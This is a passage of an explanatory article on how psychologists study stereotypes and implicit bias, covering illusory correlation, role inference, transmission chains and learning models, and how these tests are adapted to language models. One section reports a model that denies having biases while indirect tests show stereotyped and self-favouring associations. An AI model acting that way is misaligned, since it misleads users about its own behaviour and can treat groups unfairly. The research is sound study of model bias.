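# Human stereotype research and the evaluation of stereotypes in AI models

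## What are stereotypes and implicit bias, and why are they used to judge AI models?

A stereotype is a belief or association that links a social group with an attribute, such as the idea that old people are frail or that engineers are men. Psychologists have measured stereotypes since the early 1930s, at first by asking people directly what they thought of groups such as Germans, Turks, or women. Many later suspected that the answers were incomplete, so they built indirect tests to measure what was missing. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT) of 1998, which infers associations from how fast a person sorts words and pictures. Computer scientists, and some of the same psychologists, now give adapted versions of these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often conclude that the models have learned harmful associations.

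### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

People often use "stereotype", "prejudice" and "discrimination" interchangeably. Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a teaching module for psychology students, distinguishes them with the example of Margaret, who is 80 and regularly runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes Margaret is weak because she is 80 is applying a stereotype. Someone who thinks badly of her because he dislikes old people in general is showing prejudice, which is a liking or dislike of people because of their group. If her friends leave her out of a holiday because they expect an old woman to slow them down, they are discriminating, which means treating her differently because of her group.

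Any of these can occur without the others. Another edition of the module, Portland State University's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, points out that a person can dislike a group without knowing even the most superficial reason for it. Conversely, Margaret's neighbour may know that people think of the old as frail, but still be fond of her and invite her along. So a researcher who has found a stereotype still has to look for prejudice and discrimination separately.

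Psychologists disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false. Noba's module treats it as an incorrect belief, and a 1935 definition called it an impression that "conforms very little to the fact it pretends to represent". Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, collected such definitions but chose a more neutral one, a socially shared set of beliefs about the traits of people in a category. Their example was the stereotype that cheerleaders are good-looking and unintelligent. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in a later review also titled *Implicit Social Cognition*, dropped the word "belief" and defined a stereotype as an association of a group with a trait. This definition is much easier to apply to AI, because a researcher can measure whether a model links two words without deciding whether it believes anything. Under this definition, a stereotype need not be false or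 harmful.

### Explicit and implicit bias

An explicit bias is a group preference or belief that a person states when asked. Greenwald and Banaji thought their field relied far too heavily on asking people directly. In a year's issues of four social psychology journals, they found 47 studies that measured an attitude. All 47 used direct questions, and only six also used an indirect measure.

An implicit bias is a group association that a researcher infers from behaviour on an indirect task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, a man who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers. Frank may still distrust feedback from female colleagues, or hire a man over an equally qualified woman, and an implicit bias might be part of the reason.

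Greenwald and Banaji defined implicit stereotypes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead people to attribute qualities to members of a group. In other words, a past experience influences a person's judgement, and the person either does not notice or attributes the influence to the wrong cause. In one of their own studies, participants read a list of famous and non-famous names. The next day they saw those names again, mixed with new ones, and had to pick out the famous people. The non-famous names from the day before now felt familiar, and participants sometimes mistook that familiarity for fame. They did this more often with men's names, such as Peter Walker, than with women's, such as Susan Walker. The pattern came from four experiments with 186 people, and the task never asked for an opinion about men and women. Greenwald and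 Banaji took the pattern as evidence of a stereotype that links men with achievement.

The participants may have known quite well that people associate men with fame. What they presumably missed was the effect of that association on their answers. The 1995 definition covers both kinds of ignorance, and partly for that reason the word "implicit" has never settled down. It can mean:

- **unconscious**, so that the person does not know of the association, or does not know that it is at work;
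- **automatic**, so that the association comes to mind quickly and unbidden and is hard to suppress, whether or not the person knows about it;
- **indirectly measured**, so that the word describes only the researcher's method and makes no claim about the mind.

Someone who notices that "elderly" always makes her think "frail", and who cannot stop it, has an automatic association but not an unconscious one.

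Greenwald and Banaji later took "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured", and Greenwald and Lai follow them. This definition is attractive because psychologists who disagree about the unconscious can keep using the same tests. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, doubt that anyone can use it consistently. They note that Greenwald and Lai's review opens with attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness" and closes with a warning against reading "implicit" as "unconscious". They advise attitude researchers to stop using the word. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, in *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, make the narrower request that researchers who mean "unconscious" not equate unconscious bias with bias on an indirect test. For language models, "indirectly measured" is the only meaning that applies without extra assumptions, because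 calling a model's bias unconscious would first require explaining what it would mean for a model to be conscious of a bias.

Psychologists often use "bias" for any negative evaluation of one group relative to another. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, notes a narrower usage, in which an association is a bias only if it is likely to hurt a group that is already disadvantaged. Calling an association a bias in this narrower sense therefore requires first judging that it is likely to do harm.

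### How a language model learns

A language model calculates what is likely to come next in a text, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. It learns to do this in pre-training, when it receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might follow. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that did follow, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make that word slightly more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model goes through billions or trillions of examples in this way. If sentences about nurses tend to continue with "she", a model that predicts well will give "she" the higher probability, even though no programmer wrote a rule about nurses. An association in a model is a learned link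 of this kind, which makes one word more likely when another is present, while an association in a person is a learned link that makes one concept bring another to mind.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is meant to make its answers helpful and acceptable. Developers train the model further on selected examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. Many recent models also learn to write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text that comes before the answer. Post-training adjusts what the model learned from text rather than replacing it. *Assistant axis*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares pre-training to learning a huge cast of characters and post-training to putting one of them, the Assistant, centre stage. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not fully know who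 this character is, and that countless associations still shape its personality. A chatbot can therefore learn to give fair answers about women in engineering while its older associations between women, men and jobs survive, and testing is needed to find out whether they do.

### From people to models

That possibility drew psychologists' interest. A post-trained model looks rather like Frank in that it disavows bias when asked, so it is more interesting to see how it behaves when the subject doesn't come up.

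Mahzarin Banaji, Greenwald's 1995 co-author and one of the creators of the IAT, now studies language models. In a podcast interview, Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026), she dates her interest to early 2023, when she and a student typed "What are your implicit biases?" into an early GPT model. The output was "I am a white male." A month later, the same question to the same model produced a statement that biases are bad, that a machine has none, and that any it did have would come from human data. Banaji concluded that the developers had created a split between what the model has learned and what it will output, which she calls "LLM hypocrisy". Two prompts are only anecdotal evidence, since a model's output can vary between runs, but the story explains why she turned to indirect tests.

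Banaji could build on earlier work by the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan, who had looked for the associations that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) finds in people in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it. The IAT measures associations by response time, while embeddings allow them to be measured by the distance between words. For example, "elderly" is closer to "bad" than to "good". Banaji tests language models on tasks for which psychologists have plenty of human data, so that a model can be judged neutral, as biased as people, or more biased. In one such task, models paired pleasant words with their own name and unpleasant words with a competitor's. The effect disappeared when her students switched from the public website to the programming interface, but returned when they added a line telling the model that it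 was ChatGPT.

Bai and colleagues adapted the IAT more directly in the LLM Word Association Test, which they set out in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). A prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, for example half about careers and half about family, and the model must assign each word to one of two groups. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), the test is based on the idea that models trained on human language should share human associations even when their developers have taught them not to discriminate openly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the test to models with and without reasoning tokens.

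### The argument, and what it would take to support it

Much of this work aims to detect two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, apart from any decision about its members. For example, a chatbot's stories might harm people like Margaret by making every 80-year-old feeble and confused. Allocative harm occurs when a decision withholds a good such as a job, a loan or a treatment, as when a screening tool rejects Margaret's application for a part-time job because of her age. Allocative harm is easier to count, since a researcher can submit two applications that differ only in age. What counts as representational harm is disputed.

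The case for treating model associations as harms runs in four steps:

1. People absorb associations about social groups from their culture.
2. These associations affect how people treat members of those groups.
3. Language models absorb the same associations from text.
4. So the models' associations are harmful, or at least a warning of harm.

Few authors fully explain why stereotypes and implicit bias are used to judge AI models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, comes close. It likens the associations that models pick up from text to those that people hold, and argues that the models' associations can profoundly affect their decisions.

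The claim about culture needs evidence of where associations come from. In 1933, American college students described Turks as cruel, very religious and treacherous, though according to Noba most of them had never dealt with anyone from Turkey. They must have picked up these ideas somewhere, but their agreement doesn't show where. To find out, psychologists need experiments that control what participants learn about a group, and transmission chains, in which each participant learns from what the previous one recalled.

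Whether associations affect how people treat others is a question of predictive validity, meaning how well a test score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to bear on. Greenwald and Banaji expected implicit stereotypes to matter in hiring, university admissions and staff appraisals. In 1995 they admitted that no instrument could yet measure how people differ in their implicit stereotypes; the Implicit Association Test (IAT) appeared three years later. Even a strong correlation between test scores and behaviour would not show that the associations cause the behaviour. Better evidence would come from experiments that change the association and check whether the behaviour also changes.

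To show that models learn the same associations as people, researchers have to compare human and model scores on the same groups and attributes, and show that the model's scores come from its training text. They also have to say whose associations they mean. Greenwald and Banaji warned that nearly all their evidence came from North America in the late twentieth century, and that some of the specific stereotypes were probably limited to that time and place.

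A stereotyped association in a model may be harmful in itself, or it may only be a warning that the model will treat people worse. The first claim needs evidence of how a model's portrayals affect the people who read them or appear in them, and a moral argument for why those effects are wrong. Researchers can test the second by checking whether models that score higher for such associations treat people worse when they handle CVs, loan applications or patients' notes. Studies of human beings cannot settle the second claim on their own, because a model might have all the associations of an average American and act on fewer of them, or on more.

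## How does one person come to hold a stereotype?

The students who called Turks cruel without ever having dealt with one had presumably picked the idea up from other people. But someone must have formed the idea first, and psychologists have found several ways a person can form a stereotype alone, from what she sees members of a group do. She may exaggerate a real difference between groups, or come to believe in a difference between groups that are identical. To tell these cases apart, researchers often use invented groups, about which participants have no prior opinions.

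### Seeing a link that is not there

In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read short statements about good or bad things that members of Group A and Group B had done. Twice as many statements were about Group A, but the share of bad acts was 31% in both groups (8 of 26 for Group A and 4 of 13 for Group B). Knowing someone's group therefore didn't help predict how that person behaved.

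Participants in experiments of this design still come away with a better opinion of Group A. According to Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, in *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*, they give A higher ratings, often overestimate how many of B's acts were bad, and blame B for bad things that members of A did. Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, went back to the choices that Hamilton and Gifford's participants made and worked out what rate of bad behaviour they implied:

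| | Good acts | Bad acts | Actual share bad | Share bad implied by participants' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 31% | 34% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 31% | 44% |

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. It also occurs when the rare acts are good. When Hamilton and Gifford made most of the acts bad, participants linked the good acts with the smaller group. Outside the laboratory, though, crimes are rarer than decent behaviour, and most people meet fewer members of a minority than of the majority. Someone who sees both groups offend at the same rate could therefore conclude that the minority is more criminal.

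The effect has appeared many times since, though it is not always large. In *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, participants again liked the minority less and thought it had done more harm, with effect sizes of r = 0.22 and 0.26 (where 0 is no effect and 1 is the maximum). The effect may also extend beyond the opinions people state. An earlier study had found the bias only in explicit attitudes, but in *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology* it also appeared on an Implicit Association Test (IAT).

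Hamilton and Gifford thought this happens because of distinctiveness. Bad acts are unusual in their materials and so are members of Group B, so a bad act by a member of B is doubly unusual. It catches the reader's attention, stays in memory, and comes to mind too easily when she later judges the group.

The main rival explanation, from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, is information loss. People remember the 39 statements imperfectly, so their estimates of how often each group behaved badly drift towards 50-50. The drift is stronger for Group B because there were fewer statements about it. Since less than half of each group's acts were bad, the drift makes both groups look worse than they are, and makes Group B look worse than Group A. This explanation doesn't require people to remember B's bad acts especially well.

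A later experiment by Van Rooy and colleagues helps to decide between the two explanations. They described four groups of different sizes. The smallest had done two good things and nothing bad, so participants had no bad behaviour to remember. Their choices still implied that 38% of its acts were bad, the same figure as for the largest group, whose members had behaved badly a third of the time. Costello and Watts add that a range of studies have found no memory advantage for rare combinations, although textbooks still give distinctiveness as the standard account. Information loss fits well with the finding by Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) that the illusion was stronger when people had less working memory available, whether because their capacity was lower or because the experiment put their memory under extra load.

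If the illusion comes from incomplete learning, more training should remove it, but the evidence conflicts. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes one study in which the illusion disappeared with longer training and another in which it persisted after even longer training. One difference is that participants in the first study gave ratings every few trials, while those in the second gave them only at the end.

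Costello and Watts doubt that the belief is an error at all. Participants have to judge the groups, not just the statements they happened to read, and a small sample is weak evidence about a group. Suppose someone has seen N acts, of which K were bad, and knows nothing else. Her best estimate of the chance that the next act will be bad is given by Laplace's Rule of Succession:

P(bad) = (K + 1) / (N + 2)

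The rule gives 9/28, or 32%, for Group A and 5/15, or 33%, for Group B, so even a perfect reasoner would think slightly worse of B. But this gap is only one percentage point, and Hamilton and Gifford's participants showed a gap of ten. To explain the larger gap, Costello and Watts assume that people apply the rule to the few statements they still remember, and they have to set the rate of forgetting at 80% to get close to the data. Their account explains the direction of the illusion without any irrationality, but it explains the size only if people forget most of what they read.

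Sherman and colleagues propose that the illusion arises from the order in which people learn about the groups. A reader learns about Group A, the larger group, first and forms a good impression of it because most of its acts are good. When she turns to Group B, she looks for what sets it apart from Group A, and only the bad acts do. Five experiments supported this theory, but Sherman and colleagues think the illusion has several causes, and they are probably right. Information loss has better support than the original distinctiveness account, and neither rules out that people also look for contrasts.

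### Reading character from jobs

Hamilton and Gifford's two groups behaved identically, but real groups often do different things day to day, and people may infer character from what they see. Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, proposed that someone who mostly sees women looking after children will conclude that women are nurturing by nature. They applied this idea, which became known as social role theory, to "communal" traits, such as kindness, warmth and awareness of others' feelings, and "agentic" traits, such as independence, competitiveness and self-confidence.

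Job status did not explain gender stereotypes in two experiments with 964 participants. The experiments tested an initial guess that people see men as assertive because men hold more senior positions and people see bosses as assertive. Participants did rate a bank's vice-president as more agentic than its teller, but they didn't rate people in junior jobs as any more communal, so status could not explain why women seem warmer. They also rated employed women as slightly more agentic than employed men, the reverse of the stereotype.

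Everyone in those experiments had a paid job, however. For a third experiment, Eagly and Steffen gave each of 240 people a one-line description of an average woman or an average man. It said that the person worked full-time, or cared for a home and children, or it gave no occupation. Participants then rated the person on five-point scales:

| Description | Woman, communal | Man, communal | Woman, agentic | Man, agentic |
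|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occupation given | 3.81 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Works full-time | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| Cares for home and children | 4.22 | 4.11 | 3.02 | 2.90 |

Participants who didn't know a person's occupation relied on the familiar stereotype. When they did know it, sex made little difference, and they rated a man at home with his children about as warm as a woman in the same position. Participants who knew only the person's sex put the chance of full-time work at 57% for the woman and 80% for the man, so they could well have been guessing the person's role and basing their judgments on that. The one clear difference that remained when participants knew the occupation was that they saw employed women as more agentic than employed men. Further experiments suggested that participants thought women had more choice about whether to take a job, and so saw those who did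 as more driven.

This shows that people use roles as a clue to character, but not that watching women and men in their roles created the stereotype. Someone who had learned from television that women and homemakers are warm might give the same answers. Surveys across countries help somewhat. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a study that compared a 1995 Gallup poll of 22 nations with a 2023 survey of 40 nations. The stereotype of women as communal was stronger in countries where women's jobs were more concentrated in fields such as teaching. As more women earned degrees, people came to see women and men as equally competent.

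But people in every country and in both years still saw men as more agentic, even though many more women now have paid jobs. The researchers attribute this to the roles that men still dominate, from chief executive to firefighter. That is plausible, but it makes the theory rather hard to refute, because some role will nearly always fit. The causation could also run the other way. People who think women are caring may steer them into teaching, which would produce the same pattern across countries.

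### Exaggerating a real difference

Inference from roles starts with a real difference in what groups do. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, a paper in economics, set out to explain how a small difference can become a large one in people's heads. They start from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people judge a group by the traits that are most "representative" of it. A trait is representative if it is more common in the group than in whatever group people compare it with:

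representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

Here P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, and people then overestimate how common they are. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that is a higher share than elsewhere, so people picture the Irish with red hair. In the 2010 census, only about 17% of Floridians were over 65. The largest age bracket in Florida was 19 to 44, as it was in the United States as a whole, so that bracket does not distinguish Florida.

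Suppose that 10% of people in Eastville keep bees, compared with 5% in Westville. The ratio for beekeeping in Eastville is 10/5, or 2, and the ratio for *not* keeping bees is 90/95, or about 0.95. Beekeeping distinguishes Eastville from Westville, even though 90% of Eastville's people don't keep bees. In one version of the model, people multiply each true share by its ratio and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For Eastville, this gives 10 × 2 = 20 for beekeepers and 90 × 0.95 = 85 for everyone else, so people come to believe that about 19% of the town keeps bees. The same calculation for Westville gives about 2%. People therefore believe the towns differ by about 17 percentage points, when the real difference is 5.

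The model raises the ratio to a power that sets how strongly representativeness distorts belief. At a power of three, people would think that 51% of Eastvillers keep bees. In the most extreme version, they recall only the most representative type and think that everyone in Eastville is a beekeeper.

This stereotype depends on which town people compare Eastville with. If they compare it with Northville, where 20% keep bees, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the believed share falls to about 5%, although nothing in Eastville has changed. To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In a typical version, 13 of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys in exactly the same colours, while others saw blue shirts in place of the boys' green ones, so that only girls wore green. When the boys'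 shirts matched the girls', 35% of participants wrongly picked the less common colour as the most common, compared with 46% when only one group wore that colour.

Changing the shirts on the *other* group therefore had a fair-sized effect. Experiments of this simple kind came out as predicted in five of six samples, but those in which the types had a natural order, such as ages or incomes, did so in only three of five. Surveys of American liberals and conservatives also fitted the model. Respondents exaggerated the differences between the two sides, and did so more when a position was highly representative of one side.

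The model assumes that people have the true shares in memory and distort them during recall, so it doesn't explain how they learned the shares. It also predicts no stereotype when two groups are identical, because every ratio is then 1. Hamilton and Gifford's participants formed one anyway, so people must form false beliefs about equal groups in some other way.

### Giving up the search too early

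In the studies so far, researchers chose what evidence participants saw, but in ordinary life people choose whom to deal with. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) showed that this choice can be enough to create a stereotype about groups that are in fact equal, even in someone with a perfect memory and no preference for any group.

In an initial simulation, a player meets four groups and asks one person for help in each of 40 rounds. In every group, 90% of requests succeed, but the player doesn't know this. She starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so her initial estimate for each group is 50%. If the first person she asks helps her, her estimate for that person's group rises to 67%, which the Rule of Succession gives as (1 + 1)/(1 + 2). A second success in that group raises it to 75%, or (2 + 1)/(2 + 2).

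Before each round, the player draws a random guess of each group's rate of helping from the range she still finds plausible, then asks someone from the group with the highest guess. This method, called Thompson sampling, is a good way of collecting rewards. A group that helped early tends to get higher guesses, so she goes back to it. Since it nearly always helps again, she has little reason to try the others, and her estimates for them stay too low. Her own success keeps her samples of the other groups small, whereas in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment the researchers chose to give Group B a small sample.

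Bai and colleagues then had people play the same game in a fictional place called Toma City, whose four groups were the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each success earned the player a cent. Players who could choose their partners chose their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. At the end, they guessed that the favourite would help 86 times out of 100 and the least favourite 42 times. Players who met people at random guessed 93 and 76. Ranking each player's groups from best to worst always produces some gap, but the gap was 44 points for players who chose their partners and 17 for those who met them at random.

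A second, larger experiment, with 2,005 people, found the same pattern but a smaller effect. The choosers' estimates ranged from 84 down to 52, and those of players who met people at random ranged from 90 down to 68. The standardised difference between the two conditions was 0.43, compared with 1.14 in the first experiment. This supports the mechanism but suggests that the first experiment overestimated its effect.

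In the same experiment, some participants could not choose their partners and instead saw exactly the same partners and results as another player who had chosen. Their estimates ran from 89 to 54, a slightly wider spread than among those who chose. The lopsided sample therefore misled people whether or not they had selected it themselves.

When the groups really differed, players generally found the most helpful one and judged the groups more accurately, except for those they had hardly met. Bai and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the mechanism. Which group becomes the favourite depends on luck in the first few rounds, so one player will prefer the Tufa and another the Weki. This can explain why one person holds a false belief about a group, but not why a whole society holds the same one.

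### Learning from rewards with a stereotype in mind

People usually hear their society's stereotype of a group before they have much experience of that group. Some players in Toma City read beforehand that one group was wealthy and generous, and their estimates of four groups that were in fact equal became even more uneven. Schultner and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, studied how this happens and whether rejecting the stereotype helps.

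Instrumental learning means learning from the rewards that follow one's own choices. Amodio and Cikara (2021), in *The Social Neuroscience of Prejudice*, discuss it separately from semantic memory, which stores general knowledge, including stereotypes. The question is whether a stereotype that someone merely knows can change what they learn from dealing with people.

Participants in the experiments played a money-sharing game with members of two groups. The researchers described one group with positive stereotypes and the other with negative ones, but made both share equally often. Participants still came to associate the positively described group with better rewards, even when the researchers told them that the descriptions were unreliable and to ignore them.

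To find out how, Schultner and colleagues fitted a computational model to the choices. Models of this kind usually update a person's expectation after each encounter:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the other player shares and 0 if not. The stereotypes affected participants' starting expectations and their learning rates. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a woman has heard that a group is stingy and so expects its members to share 30% of the time. One of them shares. With a learning rate of 0.2, her expectation rises to 44%. If the stereotype halves her learning rate for good news, it rises only to 37%. A low starting expectation alone would matter less as she met more people, but learning less from good news can keep her expectation low for much longer, even if the group treats her as well as any other.

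Participants acquired a preference, so by the usual distinction this is a prejudice that grew out of a stereotype. Disagreeing with the stereotype did little to prevent this. A person could sincerely say that she rejects the stereotype and that her preference comes from her own experience. *The transmission of social biases through instrumental learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the same question, reports the preference in five experiments, and people who only watched the biased interactions acquired it too. However, a sharing game is a limited substitute for years of living alongside people, and a real neighbour has many more chances to prove a stereotype wrong.

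### Which of these mechanisms could work in a text predictor?

A language model in pre-training doesn't interact with Tufas or Wekis. It doesn't choose its text, and nobody in the text rewards it, so the exploration and reward mechanisms don't apply directly. Post-training does use rewards, but human raters give them for good answers, which is not much like receiving money from a member of a group.

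The distinctiveness explanation of illusory correlation requires that some events attract more attention than others, and the information-loss explanation requires imperfect memory. The Rule of Succession requires only counts, but its effect shrinks quickly as the counts grow. If Hamilton and Gifford had supplied a thousand times as many statements, the rule would give an estimate of 30.8% undesirable behaviors for both groups. The rule could therefore matter for a group that hardly appears in a model's training text, but not for women and men, who appear in it often.

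Bordalo and colleagues' ratio is easy to compute from text, but in their model the exaggeration happens when a person recalls what she knows. A program that learns to match frequencies has no obvious reason to turn 10% into 19%. It could still learn the exaggeration from writers who mention red hair whenever they describe an Irishman.

Of the explanations for how people form stereotypes, inference from roles carries over most easily to AI models. If a body of text often places women in the home and often describes people who run a home as warm, a program that learns which words go together can link women with warmth. It can do this from word statistics alone, without a motive, a memory limit or a theory of human nature. People may go further and conclude that women are warm *by nature*.

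The exploration mechanism could also affect a model indirectly. In Toma City, participants who only watched another player's choices still came to believe in differences that did not exist. Training text similarly reflects whom its writers chose to meet and write about, so a model could inherit a skewed sample from them.

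## How do stereotypes pass from person to person?

The players in Toma City ended up with different favourites by chance, but nearly everyone in a real society knows the same stereotypes, including people who think they are false. Martin, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) point out in *How societal stereotypes might form and evolve via cumulative cultural evolution* that most beliefs that people form from unlucky samples should cancel out across a population. For a whole society to share a belief, people have to pass it on, and it may change each time they do.

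In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce a story or drawing from memory, then gave each reproduction to the next person to remember, as in the party game Telephone. People tended to leave out what didn't fit their expectations and to add things that did. After many retellings the material was simpler and easier to remember. Psychologists have since used the same method, called a transmission chain, to watch stereotypes form.

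### Stereotypes from random traits

In *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014) tested whether a stereotype could arise from information that contained none. They drew 27 "aliens", one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three ways of moving. They gave each alien six personality traits, picked at random from a list of 48 that included "arrogant", "tidy" and "curious", so at first an alien's colour gave no clue to its character.

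The first participant in a chain studied 13 of the aliens and their traits, seeing each one three times for 15 seconds. She then saw all 27 and chose six traits for each from the full list. Most participants didn't notice that 14 of the aliens were new to them. The researchers took her answers for 13 random aliens, right or wrong, and gave them to the next participant to learn. They ran 24 chains of seven students, and none of the 168 students knew that their answers would go to anyone else.

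| | First participant | Seventh participant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the previous set | 15% | 46% |
| Different traits in use | 39 | 22 |
| Structure score | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Guessing would produce about 12.5% matches, so the first participants had learned very little. Later participants were much better at matching the person before them, but by the end only 13% of the original random traits were still with the right alien, which is no better than chance. The participants had gradually replaced the original information with something easier to learn.

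Participants also came to agree about aliens they had never seen. The first participant in each chain could only guess at these, but from the second onwards, answers matched the previous person's more often than chance. In one chain, participants came to describe blue aliens as mostly sensible and successful, and green ones as vulgar. A participant who saw a new green alien could therefore infer what the previous person had probably said about it.

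The structure score measures how far an alien's traits had come to depend on its colour, shape and movement. Martin and colleagues compared all 351 pairs of aliens and counted the traits each pair shared. Pairs share more traits by chance when people use fewer traits overall. Two aliens with six random traits each share 0.75 on average if the traits are drawn from 48, but about 1.6 if they are drawn from 22. To allow for this, the researchers ran 12,000 simulations that randomly assigned the traits still in use. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real overlap exceeded the simulated average, and a score above 1.96 is unlikely to arise by chance.

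Averaged over the chains, pairs of aliens with two features in common scored 6.9, pairs with one scored 4.6 and pairs with none scored 2.4. The last figure is surprisingly high, probably because participants gave some favourite traits to aliens of every kind, which would raise the overlap without creating a stereotype. The difference between 6.9 and 2.4 is therefore better evidence of stereotyping than the rise in the overall score. Structure stopped growing around the fourth participant, well short of its maximum, because people kept treating some aliens as individuals.

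Colour mattered more than shape or movement in 17 of the 24 chains. *Context and Perceptual Salience Influence the Formation of Novel Stereotypes* (Hutchison, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern when the drawings represented objects, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a special readiness to sort people by skin colour. Colour stopped dominating when the colours were harder to tell apart. Stereotypes in these chains seem to form around whatever difference is easiest to see, which in daily life is often sex, age or race.

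In the experiment, limited memory and a habit of expecting similar things to behave alike were enough to produce a stereotype about aliens. The participants had never met or competed with an alien and had no reason to dislike one. The result doesn't show that any real stereotype began this way, but it does mean that a stereotype can be widely held without being even partly true.

### The return of gender stereotypes

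*Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's existing expectations about women and men would gradually return to information that was free of them. Participants learned about 16 office workers from photographs, usually eight women and eight men. Each worker had two stereotypically feminine traits, such as "caring", two masculine ones, such as "arrogant", and two neutral ones. The women as a group had the same traits as the men. As with the aliens, each person's answers became the next person's learning material, but these chains had only four people.

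The experiments differed in the names of the workers' teams and in whether a chain included both sexes. The table gives the share of traits that fitted the stereotype (feminine for a woman or masculine for a man) and the share that went against it, for the first and then the fourth participant. Both shares started at one third.

| Experiment | Chains | Fitted the stereotype | Went against it | Gap at the end |
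|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: neutral teams | 16 | 31% → 39% | 36% → 36% | 3 points, not significant |
| 2: feminine-sounding teams | 16 | 36% → 41% | 34% → 29% | 11 points |
| 3: masculine-sounding teams | 16 | 36% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 17 points |
| 4: masculine-sounding teams, both sexes | 32 | 35% → 41% | 33% → 28% | 13 points |
| 4: masculine-sounding teams, one sex only | 32 | 33% → 36% | 34% → 37% | none |

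Experiment 1 only partly supported the prediction. Stereotyped traits became more common, but by the end they were not significantly more common than counter-stereotyped ones, and the main statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). Dallimore and colleagues suspected that the bias was too weak to show up in four steps. When they strengthened it by giving the teams names such as "community outreach" or "product factors", the stereotypes clearly returned.

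They did not return when all 16 workers were women or all were men, even though the team names were the same as in Experiment 3. When all the workers are the same sex, sex cannot help tell them apart, so participants may have stopped using it as a guide. This fits Bordalo and colleagues' idea that a stereotype depends on which other group people have in mind.

Much of the bias came from false memories. Across the first three experiments, the first participants gave wrong answers that fitted the stereotype about as often as wrong answers that went against it (26% and 27% of all answers). The fourth participants gave more wrong answers that fitted the stereotype than went against it (26% and 18%). The first participants showed no significant bias in any of the four experiments, so a test of single individuals would probably have missed the effect.

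Dallimore and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments, which would have meant publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They say this was not yet common practice when they designed the project in 2016, and they have made their data and code public. Without preregistration, though, it is hard to know how many other analyses they could have chosen, and several of their results are only just significant. The most reassuring evidence is that the pattern from Experiment 3 appeared again in Experiment 4 with new faces and twice as many chains. The participants were mostly young white women, and all the workers in the photographs were young and white.

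Participants in these chains only had to remember information and did not know they were informing anyone. In conversation, people also spend more time on information that fits a stereotype and adjust what they say to what they think the listener expects. Real conversations may therefore spread stereotypes faster than these chains did.

When people pass descriptions of a group along a chain, they can pass on liking as well as beliefs. Schmidtke and Kuperman (2024), in *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation*, showed people a few words that supposedly described either their own group or another one, and asked them to add three more. The next participants then saw some of these words. Favouritism spread much more than open hostility, as people's descriptions of their own group grew warmer faster than their descriptions of the other group grew harsher.

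### Why chains drift

Mathematical models of learning offer an explanation for this drift. They treat each person as someone who combines what she hears with a prior, which is how probable she thought each belief was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the result:

P(belief | remark) = P(remark | belief) × P(belief) / P(remark)

Suppose people can believe either that the Weki are lazy (the stereotype) or that they are like everyone else. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for the stereotype. Each person in the chain makes one remark to the next, and the remark matches the speaker's belief 80% of the time. The other 20% is noise, such as a slip of the tongue or a mishearing.

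A learner who hears that the Weki are lazy gives the stereotype a probability of 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. If she hears that they are like everyone else, the probability is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. In the model, she then samples a belief, so she adopts the stereotype with that probability rather than always adopting the more likely belief.

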